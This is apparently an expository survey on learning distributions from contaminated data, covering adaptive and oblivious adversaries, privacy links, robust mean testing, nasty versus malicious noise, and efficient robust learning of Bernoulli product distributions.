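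In the rare-disease example, the deleted records described only the 1% of patients with the disease, so the TV error stayed small. In the marker family with j = 10, the 1% of points that the adversary deletes describe another 9% of the data. In a Gaussian, by contrast, every region of the data reflects the same mean and covariance, so the learner can estimate both from the points that remain.

The counterexample depends on having infinitely many candidates that are far apart. Independent bits and Bayes nets with a fixed number of variables need only a finite list of candidates at any spacing, as does any family on a finite set of outcomes, so the minimum-distance method can handle deletion for these families. For Gaussians with an unrestricted mean, a rough estimate of the location makes the list finite. In the marker family, random halves of longer and longer ranges are all far apart, and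 once the marker is deleted, the remaining data don't narrow them down.

Data on a computer come from a finite set of outcomes, so the counterexample cannot occur exactly, but a finite version can still require an impractical number of samples. Suppose j = 10 and Aᵢ can be any subset of the first billion numbers. With probability 99%, 460 clean samples are enough to identify the distribution exactly. If the adversary deletes the marker, the learner needs at least 250 million samples to reach an error of about 1.1%, by the lemma.

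The same family shows that a compression scheme for clean data does not imply one for contaminated data, a question earlier work had left open. In a compression scheme, an encoder who knows the distribution picks a few sample points and sends them, perhaps with some extra bits, to a decoder who must approximately reconstruct the distribution. Earlier work had shown that any family with such a scheme is learnable. The marker family has a scheme that sends a single point, which is the marker if it occurs in the sample and (0, 0) otherwise. It cannot have a robust scheme, because that would make it robustly learnable, which it is not.

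### No simple test for learnability

The general proof treats the clean-data learner as a black box, partly because no known property identifies which families of distributions are learnable. In contrast, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension, a whole number that measures how varied the rules are, is finite. The VC dimension also determines how many examples are necessary, up to a constant factor.

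Lechner and Ben-David proved that no whole number can play this role for distributions. If one did, each value i = 1, 2, 3, … would come with a function fᵢ(k) bounding the number of samples needed for accuracy 1/k. The function max(f₁(k), …, f_k(k)) + 1 eventually exceeds each of these bounds. Some learnable family needs at least that many samples, so none of the bounds can apply to it. Constructions like the marker family are examples, because a faster-growing g makes the marker rarer and the family slower to learn.

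In the published version, Lechner and Ben-David (2024) note that this does not rule out a measure that changes with the target accuracy. Lechner and Ben-David (2026) studied such measures in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning* and again reached a negative answer.

### The link to differential privacy

An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, plus a small allowance. Privacy is pure if the allowance is zero and approximate otherwise. Differential privacy resembles robustness, but only pure privacy guarantees protection against deletion. Ben-David and colleagues prove that any family learnable with pure privacy is also learnable under TV contamination, with error 3ε relative to P′, because pure privacy implies a finite list of candidates. Changing N records one at a time can turn any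 dataset into any other, so the probability of an output changes by at most the N-th power of the fixed factor. A learner that succeeds on many well-separated distributions must then output an approximation of each with at least some minimum probability, whatever the dataset. These probabilities add up to at most 1, which limits how many such distributions the family can contain. The marker family is learnable with approximate privacy, because a learner can count the markers with a private histogram, but it is not learnable under deletion.

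A family can be robustly learnable without being learnable with pure privacy. Bun, Kamath and colleagues (2024) note in *Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable* that one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and an unrestricted mean are learnable, but not with pure privacy. The median estimates their mean under both kinds of contamination.

Bun and colleagues also studied approximate privacy, using a family with a similar "key". A small share of the samples are whole strings of d independent bits, and each of the others gives the value of only one bit. Without privacy, a learner can reach a certain fixed accuracy with a number of samples that does not depend on d. With approximate privacy, that number grows roughly like √d. Because the family contains distributions for every d, no finite number of samples is enough for a private learner.

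The usual definition of learnability requires learning to every accuracy, and this family is not known to meet it. Under that definition, *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* proves that every learnable family is also learnable with approximate privacy. This includes families that stop being learnable when data are deleted. The same holds for agnostic learning, although the constant rises from C to 8C² + 9C, for example from 3 to 99.

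## 2021–2025: Adversaries that see the sample first

Under strong contamination, unlike Huber contamination, the adversary can delete good data as well as add bad data, and it chooses the corruption after seeing the sample. These differences are easy to confuse because papers often compare only these two models. The table's rows separate adversaries by what they may change, and its columns by when they act.

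| | Before anyone draws the sample | After seeing the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | Huber contamination | adaptive additive contamination |
| Delete only | subtractive contamination | adaptive subtractive contamination |
| Add and delete | TV contamination | strong contamination |

The Huber and TV adversaries both act before the sample is drawn, so the separation between them for fast Gaussian algorithms does not show how much an adversary gains by seeing the sample first. Until recently, few researchers had studied that gain systematically.

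### Imitating an adversary who cannot see the data

An adversary that sees the sample can imitate one that does not. For example, a TV adversary with a budget of 10% can make a fair coin land heads 60% of the time. A strong adversary can produce the same distribution by changing each tails in the finished sample to heads with probability 20%, without using the other flips.

The only obstacle is the limit on how many flips the adversary may change. In 10,000 flips, the rule changes about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A strong adversary limited to 1,000 changes would need more than allowed about half the time. With a limit of 1,100, or 11%, this would happen about once in 2,000 samples.

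The general argument is a coupling, which means drawing two samples together so that they agree as often as possible. If P′ is within TV distance ε of P, the wheel argument gives pairs of draws, one from P and one from P′, that differ with probability at most ε. N such pairs form a clean sample and a TV-contaminated sample side by side. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that they differ in more than

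εN + √(N·ln(1/δ)/2)

places is at most δ. A strong adversary with budget ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) can therefore turn the clean sample into the contaminated one with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million samples and δ = 0.1%, the extra budget is about 0.19 percentage points. Any guarantee against strong contamination at this slightly higher budget also holds against TV contamination at ε, with the failure probability increased by at most δ.

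### When seeing the sample helps

The converse is false for some algorithms. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that takes many flips of a fair coin and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 flips, this happens about 1% of the time. A TV adversary with a budget of 0.5% can only make the coin slightly biased, which leaves the probability at about 1%. A strong adversary with the same budget can change 50 flips, and the number of heads is never more than 50 away from a multiple of 100, so it can force a "yes" every time.

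The learner can prevent this by collecting 100,000 flips and running the algorithm on a random 10,000 of them. The adversary still controls the exact number of heads in the larger sample, but the number in the random subsample varies with a standard deviation of about 47, so the probability of a "yes" is about 1% again.

Statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which use only averages of the data, do not need this precaution. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2022 that if an SQ algorithm works against an oblivious adversary, it also works against the corresponding adaptive one. The learner only has to answer each query with the sample average, rounded to a multiple of the tolerance τ. For k queries and failure probability δ, it needs on the order of (k·log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/τ² samples, as it does for clean data.

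The proof for a single query considers the highest average that the adaptive adversary can produce from a given clean sample. Changing one clean point changes this maximum by at most about 2/N, so the maximum is nearly the same for almost all samples. Its typical value also cannot exceed what an oblivious adversary can achieve, because an oblivious adversary can choose the distribution obtained by drawing a clean sample, letting the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and picking one of the resulting points at random. The proof handles several queries by combining them into a single weighted query.

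The result covers most of the methods in use, since every statistical algorithm known in 2022 to be robust to adversarial noise could be written in SQ form, according to that year's paper. The result also means that the SQ lower bound for Gaussian means under TV contamination is the same whether or not the adversary sees the data.

### Subsampling for every algorithm

For algorithms outside the SQ class, the 2022 paper proved that subsampling removes the advantage of adaptivity when the adversary can only add data, and conjectured that it always does. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved the conjecture in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

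A cost function can describe each type of corruption by assigning a value to changing any data point x into any other point y. The value is infinite if the adversary may not make that change, and the average value over all the data may not exceed 1. Under TV and strong contamination, every change has value 1/ε. Under deletion, the adversary may only replace a point with a blank, which also has value 1/ε. An adaptive adversary must keep the average within the limit on the actual sample, while an oblivious adversary must do so only over the distribution.

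Suppose an algorithm uses N samples. Let K be the largest number of values that a single data point can have after corruption, counting its original value. The learner draws

M = O(N⁴·(ln K)²/γ⁴)

samples and runs the algorithm on a random N of them. Now take any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether it is within 0.1 of the truth. The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can force is within γ of the highest that the oblivious adversary can force on N samples. This holds for every algorithm and every distribution. Both adversaries have the same ε, and the learner does not need to know it.

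For an adversary who only deletes points, K is 2 regardless of how many data points are possible, because each point either stays or disappears. For TV contamination of strings of d bits, K is 2^d, so ln K is about 0.69d. With 100 bits, N = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ samples, ignoring the constant. The theorem shows that the number of samples needed is polynomial, but the bound is too large to be practical.

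Continuous data have infinitely many possible values, so the theorem applies only after rounding. With b bits of precision in each coordinate, ln K is about 0.69bd, which is usually still polynomial in N.

Some adaptive strategies produce subsamples that no single oblivious corruption can reproduce, so the theorem cannot be proved by matching each strategy with one such corruption. For example, with a budget of 1/2, a strong adversary who sees flips of a fair coin can turn them all into heads or all into tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Each flip in the subsample is then equally likely to be heads or tails, but any two flips always agree. Independent flips of one coin cannot do both. An oblivious adversary can produce the same data by first tossing a fair coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". One of these choices is at least as harmful as the average of both, so the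 oblivious adversary can make that choice every time.

Blanc and Valiant show that such a mixture always exists. They condition on the values of k randomly chosen points in the corrupted sample. If k is of order N²·ln K/γ², any N of the remaining points are then nearly independent. But fixing too many points could leave a distribution that no oblivious adversary is allowed to choose. To avoid this, M must be of order N²·k·ln K/γ², which gives the fourth power in the theorem.

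The learner sometimes needs polynomially more data when the adversary can see the sample. Suppose each record is a number drawn uniformly either from all the numbers up to a million or from an unknown random set of 10,000 of them, and the adversary may delete half the data. An adversary who doesn't see the sample can at most double the rate at which numbers repeat. Repeats are then common only with the small set, so a few hundred records are enough to distinguish the two cases. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats. With the small set, it can usually leave the learner with only distinct numbers until the learner receives about 8,000 records, and these look like a random selection from the million.

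Blanc and Valiant prove that this kind of problem requires about √m samples against oblivious deletion and about m against adaptive deletion, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the size of the full range. Adaptivity can thus square the number of samples required. In the worst case, the number of samples that subsampling needs therefore grows as N to a power between 2 and 4.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

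The same effect occurs in a standard problem about Gaussians. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, consider a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The learner must decide whether its mean is 0 or at least a distance α from 0. With clean data, this takes about √d/α² samples. Under oblivious contamination, the number is

max{√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)·ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)},

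and under adaptive contamination it is

max{√d/α², dε²/α⁴}.

Both formulas omit logarithmic factors. They assume that α is at most a constant and that ε is smaller than α by a logarithmic factor, since otherwise the test is impossible. The adaptive formula follows from earlier work on private testing by Shyam Narayanan, a co-author.

For a million coordinates, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the formulas give these numbers, ignoring constants:

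| Task | Samples |
|---|---|
| Test, clean data | 100,000 |
| Test, oblivious adversary | 215,000 |
| Test, adaptive adversary | 1,000,000 |
| Estimate the mean to within 0.1, either adversary | 100,000,000 |

The simplest test adds up the data points and checks whether the sum is unusually long. The squared length of the sum is about Nd if the mean is 0, and larger by about α²N² if the mean is at distance α from 0. With the numbers above and 100,000 clean samples, the difference is about 100 million.

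An adversary that sees the data can defeat this test with a single bad point. It can add a point in the direction of the sum of all the others, which increases the squared length of that sum by about 600 million. The new point is about 1,000 from the centre, as are nearly all good points, so its length does not look unusual.

An oblivious adversary has to choose its bad points before the good points are drawn. In a million dimensions, a direction chosen in advance is almost perpendicular to the sum of the good points, so the bad points barely change the length of that sum. An adaptive adversary's advantage comes from the inner product between the sums of the good and bad points. Even after the learner removes groups of points that look suspicious, an adaptive adversary can make this inner product about εN^(3/2)√d. An oblivious adversary whose bad points have sums of ordinary length can make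 it only about N√(εd) when the mean is 0. With 500,000 samples, the inner product is about 3.5 billion in the adaptive case and 50 million in the oblivious case, while the learner is looking for a difference of α²N², or 2.5 billion. The adaptive inner product falls below α²N² when N exceeds dε²/α⁴, which explains the second term of the adaptive formula.

To benefit from obliviousness, the learner must remove bad points without making the good ones depend on them. If a filter uses the whole sample, the bad points influence which good points it removes. Canonne and colleagues split the sample in two, use the first half to find suspicious directions, and remove from the second half only points that lie too far out along those directions. The cut-off is so high that the filter almost certainly removes no good points. The procedure takes exponential time.

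For polynomial-time algorithms, the gap seems to disappear. Canonne and colleagues give a quadratic-time test that matches the adaptive formula when α is at least of order ε√log(1/ε). They also prove that low-degree polynomial tests need dε²/α⁴ samples even under Huber contamination. An earlier reduction from planted clique, a standard hard problem of finding a hidden group in a random network, also suggests that fast algorithms cannot do better.

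Deletion doesn't explain the gap either. The oblivious adversary here chooses its bad points in advance, and they replace a random selection of good ones, so in effect it only adds data. The lower bound for adaptive adversaries holds even if they can only add data. The oblivious adversary is slightly stronger than Huber's because it can coordinate its bad points instead of drawing them independently. The paper conjectures that this difference also changes the number of samples needed.

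The separation is compatible with the subsampling theorem, because that theorem allows a polynomial increase in the sample size. For example, if α is about 1/√d and ε is smaller by only a logarithmic factor, the test needs about d^(3/2) samples against an oblivious adversary and d² against an adaptive one. This is an increase from N to N^(4/3), well below the N⁴ that the theorem allows. By contrast, Vallinayagam and colleagues found that when testing between two fixed distributions, adaptivity has no more effect than a slight rescaling of ε.

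The two results have different implications for data poisoning. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence, since an attacker who cannot see the data is sometimes weaker. Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy does not add much robustness. Both views are reasonable, because secrecy can reduce the amount of data a learner needs in some problems, but a learner with polynomially more data can usually do without it.

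### When the data can take infinitely many values

If an adversary can add any of infinitely many values, ln K is infinite and the subsampling theorem gives no guarantee. Lechner and colleagues proved that the equivalence can fail in this case. Their proof uses the marker family, in which a rare marker identifies the finite set from which many of the other points come. The family is learnable under Huber contamination because a learner can use fresh data to reject any fake marker that does not fit them.

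An adversary who sees the sample can choose a fake marker that fits it. In the version with j = 10, markers make up 1% of the data and members of the set 9%. Suppose the true set is a huge set B. The adversary picks a random half of B that includes every member of B in the sample, then adds as many markers for that half as there are for B. If the true set is a random half of B, the adversary adds markers for B. In both cases, the learner sees equal numbers of markers for B and for a half of B, and both sets are consistent with all the other data. Holding back some data to test the candidates does not help, because the adversary saw those points too.

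The two possible distributions are about 5.5% apart, while the adversary needs a budget of only about 1%. With j = 1,000, the distance between them is about 500 times the budget. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error of Cε for the whole family, for any constant C.

The proof turns a strategy for deleting data into one for adding it. If an adversary can make samples from two distributions look alike by deleting what is distinctive in each, it can also do so by adding to each sample what is distinctive in the other. Huber's adversary cannot do this because the added data must match the particular good points in the sample, which it does not see. So for learnability in general, allowing additions after seeing the sample can be as harmful as allowing deletions. On a finite set of possible values, the subsampling theorem rules out a complete failure to learn, although the required sample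 size may be enormous.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists have asked the same questions about malicious and nasty noise, the closest counterparts of Huber and strong contamination in binary classification. A malicious adversary cannot choose which examples to replace, and it sees only the earlier examples when it replaces one. A nasty adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. The models thus differ in both deletion and adaptivity.

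With unlimited computing time, the distinction changes the achievable error by only a constant factor, because a learner can search for the rule that agrees with the most examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, studied polynomial-time learners. They used the subsampling theorem to deal with adaptivity, so the remaining question was whether replacing examples is harder to handle than adding them.

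The answer depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. If it must, the two models are essentially equivalent. A class of rules that is learnable to error a in polynomial time with malicious noise at rate ε is also learnable with nasty noise at the same rate, to error

1.01·(a(1 − ε) + ε).

This is because deleting correctly labelled examples does not make any of the remaining labels wrong. If an adversary removes the records of some tall patients from a dataset for diagnosing a disease, the other diagnoses are still correct, but the learner trains on a different mix of patients. A learner that works for every mix can handle this. The term ε covers the difference between the mix it trained on and the true one. If we ignore the factor of 1.01, substituting ε/(1 − ε), the best possible error for fixed rules under malicious noise, into the formula gives 2ε, the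 best possible error for fixed rules under nasty noise.

A learner that has to estimate the distribution cannot use this argument, because the mix of patients is what it is trying to learn. Deletion can therefore make distribution learning impossible even without a time limit, but it does not make it impossible to learn rules.

If the learner only has to work for one known distribution of inputs, the two models can be very different. Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most of cryptography requires. For any number r, the 2026 paper by Blanc and colleagues then constructs a class of rules on uniformly random strings of bits with these properties:

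- A polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class to high accuracy with malicious noise at some constant rate ε.
- No polynomial-time algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate ε/r.

Like the marker family, the construction hides the information needed to learn most of the data in a small part of it. The labels on that part spell out a codeword, with many repetitions. The codeword determines the secret key of a pseudorandom function, which generates the remaining labels. Without the key, those labels look like coin flips.

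A malicious adversary cannot reliably remove the examples that reveal a bit of the codeword. It can add examples with the opposite label, but the learner sees two labels for the same input and knows that the bit is unreliable. The code lets the learner narrow the codeword down to a short list even when many bits are missing, then test each candidate on the rest of the data. A nasty adversary can change every 1 in the codeword to 0, leaving the learner with a string of zeros that reveals nothing. This takes little budget because the codewords contain few 1s.

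This class is artificial, and some natural classes are learnable in polynomial time under nasty noise even for a fixed distribution. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives such an algorithm for rules that compare a weighted sum of bits with a threshold, when the inputs are uniformly random. Its error is at most a fixed power of ε plus an arbitrarily small term. The guarantee is weak, though. When only the labels are corrupted, the proven power is 1/25, so the error bound is 0.83 at ε = 1%, which is worse than guessing, and it falls to 0.1 only when ε is about 10⁻²⁵.

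Blanc and colleagues also show that the gap is small for a broad class of algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with the label "yes" and once with "no" does not affect their output. Many methods that use only correlations between inputs and labels do this. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, a polynomial-time learner can tolerate nasty noise at rate cε for any constant c below 1/2.

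The factor of one half arises because an adversary who can only add data needs two additions to imitate replacing a good example with a bad one. The first contradicts the good example and cancels it, and the second supplies the bad example. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on this factor. The learner in the artificial class does better against malicious noise because it uses contradictions as evidence of tampering instead of ignoring them.

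## 2022–2026: Bernoulli product distributions learned almost optimally

In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues built a filter for learning distributions of independent bits. When some bits are almost always 0 or almost always 1, the filter guarantees a TV error only of order √(ε·log(1/ε)). The minimum-distance method reaches an error of about 2ε but takes exponential time. At ε = 0.01%, the filter's bound is about 3%, ignoring constants, while the minimum-distance error is about 0.02%.

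The gap remained until October 2025, when Arulandu and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(ε·log(1/ε)), or about 0.09% at the same ε. Their April 2026 revision adds evidence that fast algorithms cannot do much better under TV contamination.

### Two bounds on the distance between products

The weak guarantee came from the way the 2016 proof measured error. The learner ends up with an estimate qᵢ of each bit's true probability pᵢ, and the proof has to turn the differences into a bound on the TV distance. Computing that distance exactly is #P-hard, so at least as hard as any NP problem, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. Proofs therefore rely on simpler bounds, and there are two standard ones:

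TV ≤ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| and TV ≲ √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/pᵢ)

The first bound holds because two strings drawn as a pair can differ only if some bit differs. The second comes from the Hellinger distance and holds up to a constant factor if no pᵢ is above 2/3. The learner can ensure this by swapping 0 and 1 in the bits that are mostly 1.

Each bound can be far too large:

| | Sum of differences | Hellinger-type bound | Actual TV distance |
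|---|---|---|---|
| One bit with probability 0.01 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 fair bits, each shifted by 0.0001 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| All of these bits together | 1.01 | 0.101 | 0.014 |

With the fair bits, the shifts add one extra 1 to a count that already varies by about 50 from record to record. The sum of differences doesn't account for this noise. With the rare bit, one record in a hundred shows which distribution the data came from, and the other 99 contain almost no information. The Hellinger-type bound handles this case badly.

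Avital and colleagues give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor for all products. For each bit of a random string, let U be the difference between the two products' probabilities of the observed value, divided by their sum. The TV distance is then about the average of √(ΣU²), capped at 1, over strings whose probabilities lie halfway between the two products. For the rare bit, U is 1 in the half percent of strings where the bit is 1, and −0.005 otherwise, so the average of |U| is 0.01, which is the correct distance. Taking the square root after averaging, as the Hellinger-type bound in effect does, gives 0.07. That bound is loosest when the evidence is concentrated in a few strings.

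With a 1% budget, even Huber's adversary can make a bit that is always 0 look like a bit that is 1 with probability 0.01. Every method therefore has an error of order √ε on some distributions under the Hellinger-type measure used in the 2016 proof, even with unlimited time. A better filter would not have changed this, so proving a smaller TV error required a different measure.

### Splitting the bits between the bounds

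Arulandu and colleagues measure the error by how well a scoring rule can expose it. A rule assigns a weight yᵢ to each bit, and a record's score is the sum of the weights of the bits that are 1. Two conditions limit the weights:

- No weight is larger than 1 in absolute value.
- Σ pᵢyᵢ² is at most 1, which keeps the variance of the score at 1 or less.

The new measure is the largest difference in average score that any allowed rule can produce between the two products:

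‖p − q‖ₚ = max Σ yᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

Mathematicians call this kind of quantity a dual norm because a set of tests defines it. With only the first condition, the best weights would all be 1 or −1, giving the sum of differences. With only the second, the result would be the Hellinger-type bound.

For the rare bit alone, the best weight is 1, which gives a measure of 0.01. For the 10,000 fair bits alone, the second condition limits the weights to about 0.014 each, which gives a measure of 0.014. When all the bits are combined, a rule can still give the rare bit a weight of 1 and the fair bits almost the same weights, so the measure is about 0.024. The TV distance is at most a constant times this measure, and the bound is tight up to constant factors.

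The proof sorts the bits by relative error, |pᵢ − qᵢ|/pᵢ, from largest to smallest. It puts bits into a first group until their probabilities add up to about 1, then uses the sum of differences for that group and the Hellinger-type bound for the rest. A typical record has only about one 1 in the first group, so there is too little noise there for the Hellinger-type bound to help much.

If the first group contributes more, a rule with weights of 1 and −1 on its bits achieves the bound. Otherwise, a rule can weight the second group's bits in proportion to their relative errors. These weights stay below 1 because no relative error in the second group exceeds any in the first.

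### Why the best rule is hard to find

As with Gaussians, outliers that move the average score by η add about η²/ε to the variance of the score. Let A be the covariance matrix of the data with its diagonal set to zero, as in the 2016 filter for bits. The error in the mean, by the new measure, is at most

√(ε · max yᵀAy) + O(ε·log(1/ε)),

where the maximum is over the allowed rules. If no rule finds much extra variance, the learner can trust the observed frequencies.

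Dropping the diagonal loses little here. The diagonal terms change by about Σ yᵢ²(pᵢ − qᵢ). Since the squared weights yᵢ² also form an allowed rule, this change is at most of the same order as the error in the mean.

For Gaussians, the corresponding maximum is an eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly, but under the new conditions finding the maximum is intractable. Suppose there are 1,000 bits, each with probability 1 in 1,000. Any weights between −1 and 1 then satisfy the second condition, and the maximum of yᵀAy occurs when every weight is 1 or −1, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns to choose from. A special case of this search is the NP-hard problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

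Arulandu and colleagues therefore search a larger set that is easier to handle. They replace the products yᵢyⱼ with the entries of a matrix M that must satisfy these conditions:

- M is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv is never negative.
- No entry is larger than 1 in absolute value.
- Σ Mᵢᵢpᵢ ≤ 1.
- Σ Mᵢⱼ²pᵢpⱼ ≤ 1, over all pairs i and j.
- Σ pᵢ·(the largest Mᵢⱼ² in row i) ≤ 1.

Every allowed rule y gives a matrix that meets all five conditions, so the search cannot miss a suspicious rule. The matrices that meet these conditions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set, so standard optimization methods can find the best M in polynomial time. The last condition amounts to exponentially many inequalities, but these methods only need to find one that a given matrix violates, which a computer can do quickly.

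The larger set contains matrices that don't correspond to any single rule, and some of them might flag clean data. Most of the proof goes into ruling this out. A record x gets the score (x − μ)ᵀM(x − μ), where μ is the mean. The proof shows that, for every allowed M, the probability that a clean record's score exceeds its average by t falls at least as fast as exp(−c√t), for some constant c > 0. The ε fraction of clean records with the highest scores therefore has scores of order log²(1/ε), the same order as the square of a single rule's score.

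To prove this, Arulandu and colleagues divide the bits at random into two groups and consider only pairs with one bit in each. Once the bits in one group are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the bits in the other, so standard bounds apply.

### The reweighting filter

Before the search, the algorithm sets aside extremely rare bits, as the 2016 algorithm for arbitrary bits does. Because the pᵢ are unknown, it uses the observed frequencies to decide which matrices to allow. This could fail if the adversary had deleted most of the 1s in some bit. However, by a 2016 lemma, such data are also a corrupted sample, with a budget of 1.2ε, from another product distribution in which no bit's true probability is more than three times its observed frequency.

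The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Give every record the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance matrix, and set the diagonal of the matrix to zero.
3. Find the allowed M for which ΣMᵢⱼAᵢⱼ is largest in absolute value. If this value is at most a constant times ε·log²(1/ε), output the product distribution with the weighted mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, compute each record's score and take the highest-scoring records that together have slightly more than 2ε of the weight.
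5. Reduce the weight of each of these records in proportion to its score, so that the top one loses all its weight, and return to step 2.

Unlike the 2016 filter for Gaussians, this one mostly lowers the weights of records instead of deleting them. It only needs to guarantee that the bad records lose more weight than the good ones in each round. Since the bad records start with a total weight of ε, the good ones lose at most ε in total. The guarantee holds because, when the value in step 3 is large, bad records account for most of the score among the top records.

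Suppose there are 1,000 bits, each with probability 0.1%, and an adversary with a budget of ε = 1% adds records with ten 1s in random places. Each bit's frequency rises only from 0.1% to 0.109%, but the sum of the frequencies rises from 1 to 1.09, and the learned distribution would be off by about 0.033. Because the probabilities add up to about 1, a rule can give every bit a weight of about 1, which makes a record's score roughly its number of 1s. Only about one clean record in ten million has ten or more 1s, so the bad records stand out. Their effect on step 3 is about 0.7, compared with 0.21 for ε·log²(1/ε).

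Records with four 1s would contribute only 0.05, so the filter would keep them. About 2% of clean records have at least four 1s, so the filter cannot separate these outliers from ordinary variation. The outliers cause a TV error of about 0.011.

### Accuracy and sample size

The output is within O(ε·log(1/ε)) of the true product distribution in TV distance, even under strong contamination. The factor is log(1/ε) rather than the √log(1/ε) for Gaussian means because scores with weights up to 1 can have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The most extreme ε fraction of clean scores can lie as far as order log(1/ε) from the average, and outliers among them can go undetected.

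| | TV error | At ε = 1% | Samples | For d = 100, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | √(ε·log(1/ε)) | 0.21 | d⁶/ε³ | 10¹⁸ |
| October 2025 version | ε·log(1/ε) | 0.046 | d⁴/ε² | 10¹² |
| April 2026 version | ε·log(1/ε) | 0.046 | d²/ε² | 10⁸ |

The table omits constants, as well as logarithmic factors in the sample sizes. Even with clean data, any learner needs on the order of d/ε² samples, as Bhattacharyya, John and colleagues (2025) recall in *Product distribution learning with imperfect advice*. In this example, that is a million samples, a hundredth of what the new algorithm uses. The extra factor of d comes from the matrix search, for which the clean sample has to behave well for every quadratic score at once. The family of these scores has a VC dimension of order d².

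A learner who needs only the vector of probabilities, to within ε√log(1/ε) in Euclidean distance, can use simpler scores. Arulandu and colleagues write out a proof that a filter then succeeds with about d/ε² samples, a result they describe as previously unpublished folklore.

The algorithm is a theoretical result so far. Each round solves an optimization problem over a d × d matrix, and the proof guarantees only that each round removes at least one record. In the example, the algorithm could therefore take up to 10⁸ rounds, each optimizing over a matrix with 10,000 entries.

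The learner does not have to know ε. It can run the algorithm with a small contamination budget, rerun it with the budget doubled each time up to 1/2, and choose among the outputs by hypothesis selection. The outputs depend on the same corrupted data as the selection step, which could bias the choice. To avoid this, the learner rounds every estimated probability to a fixed grid, so the outputs belong to a finite list chosen before the data arrive. The list is enormous, but the logarithm of its size is only about d, so selection needs no more than about d/ε² samples.

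### Lower bounds for the mean

The first evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid some extra factor in the error was for the easier task of estimating the vector of probabilities in Euclidean distance. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Discrete Product Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2022) proves that, under TV contamination, an SQ algorithm with error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε) needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a tolerance smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. The 2016 filter achieves error of this order.

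The proof adapts the Gaussian construction with a hidden direction, replacing the direction with a hidden set of m bits. Before contamination, each hidden bit is 1 with probability 1/2 + δ/√m, and all other bits are fair. The adversary then alters the distribution of the number of 1s among the hidden bits so that its first k moments equal those for fair bits. This requires a budget of order δk²/√log(1/δ), so when k is fixed, an adversary with budget ε can hide a δ of order ε√log(1/ε).

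A learner who knew the hidden set could count the 1s in it and look at the distribution of that count. But when the set contains m = 10,000 of the 300,000 bits, one can choose exponentially many sets so that any two share fewer than 1,000 bits. Each matched moment shrinks the correlation between the data for two such sets by at least a factor of 10. With nine matched moments, the correlation is of order 10⁻¹⁰, so hardly any query can distinguish the data for more than a few of the sets from purely fair bits.

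The same paper treats Ising models, in which bits influence each other in pairs. In the models it covers, linked bits tend to agree and the total influence on any bit stays below a fixed limit less than 1. An earlier algorithm learns these models to TV error O(ε·log(1/ε)). The paper proves that efficient SQ algorithms cannot reach a smaller order, although the information-theoretic limit is of order ε. The hidden set now consists of bits that influence each other slightly, which changes the variance of their count instead of its mean. This gives the same log(1/ε) factor as in the Gaussian bound for covariance.

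### Why TV distance is harder here

For Gaussians with a known covariance, learning the mean and learning the distribution are the same task. For bits, errors of the same size in the vector of probabilities can give very different TV distances. For example, 10,000 bits that are always 0 and 10,000 independent bits that are each 1 with probability 0.0001 have probability vectors only 0.01 apart in Euclidean distance. But the second product gives at least one 1 in 63% of records and the first never does, so their TV distance is 0.63.

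The TV distance is always at least a constant times the distance between the vectors, so the 2022 bound also applies to learning in TV distance. It left open whether the true factor for fast algorithms is √log(1/ε), log(1/ε) or something in between.

The April 2026 version by Arulandu and colleagues almost settles this for SQ algorithms. To reach a TV error of smaller order than

ε·log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε),

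an SQ algorithm needs either more queries than any fixed power of d or a tolerance smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, even if it knows ε. The algorithm's own error is larger than this by only a factor of log log(1/ε), which is about 1.5 at ε = 1%.

Fair bits could not have given this bound, because the 2016 filter already does better on them. The new construction uses very unbalanced bits. With 10,000 bits, each is 1 with probability 1%, except in a set of about 100, hidden by the adversary, where the probability is 1% × (1 + δ). A record therefore has an average of 1 + δ ones in the hidden set instead of 1, which shifts the distribution by about 0.37δ in TV distance. The vector of probabilities moves by only δ/10 in Euclidean distance, so the bound does not apply to a learner who needs just the mean.

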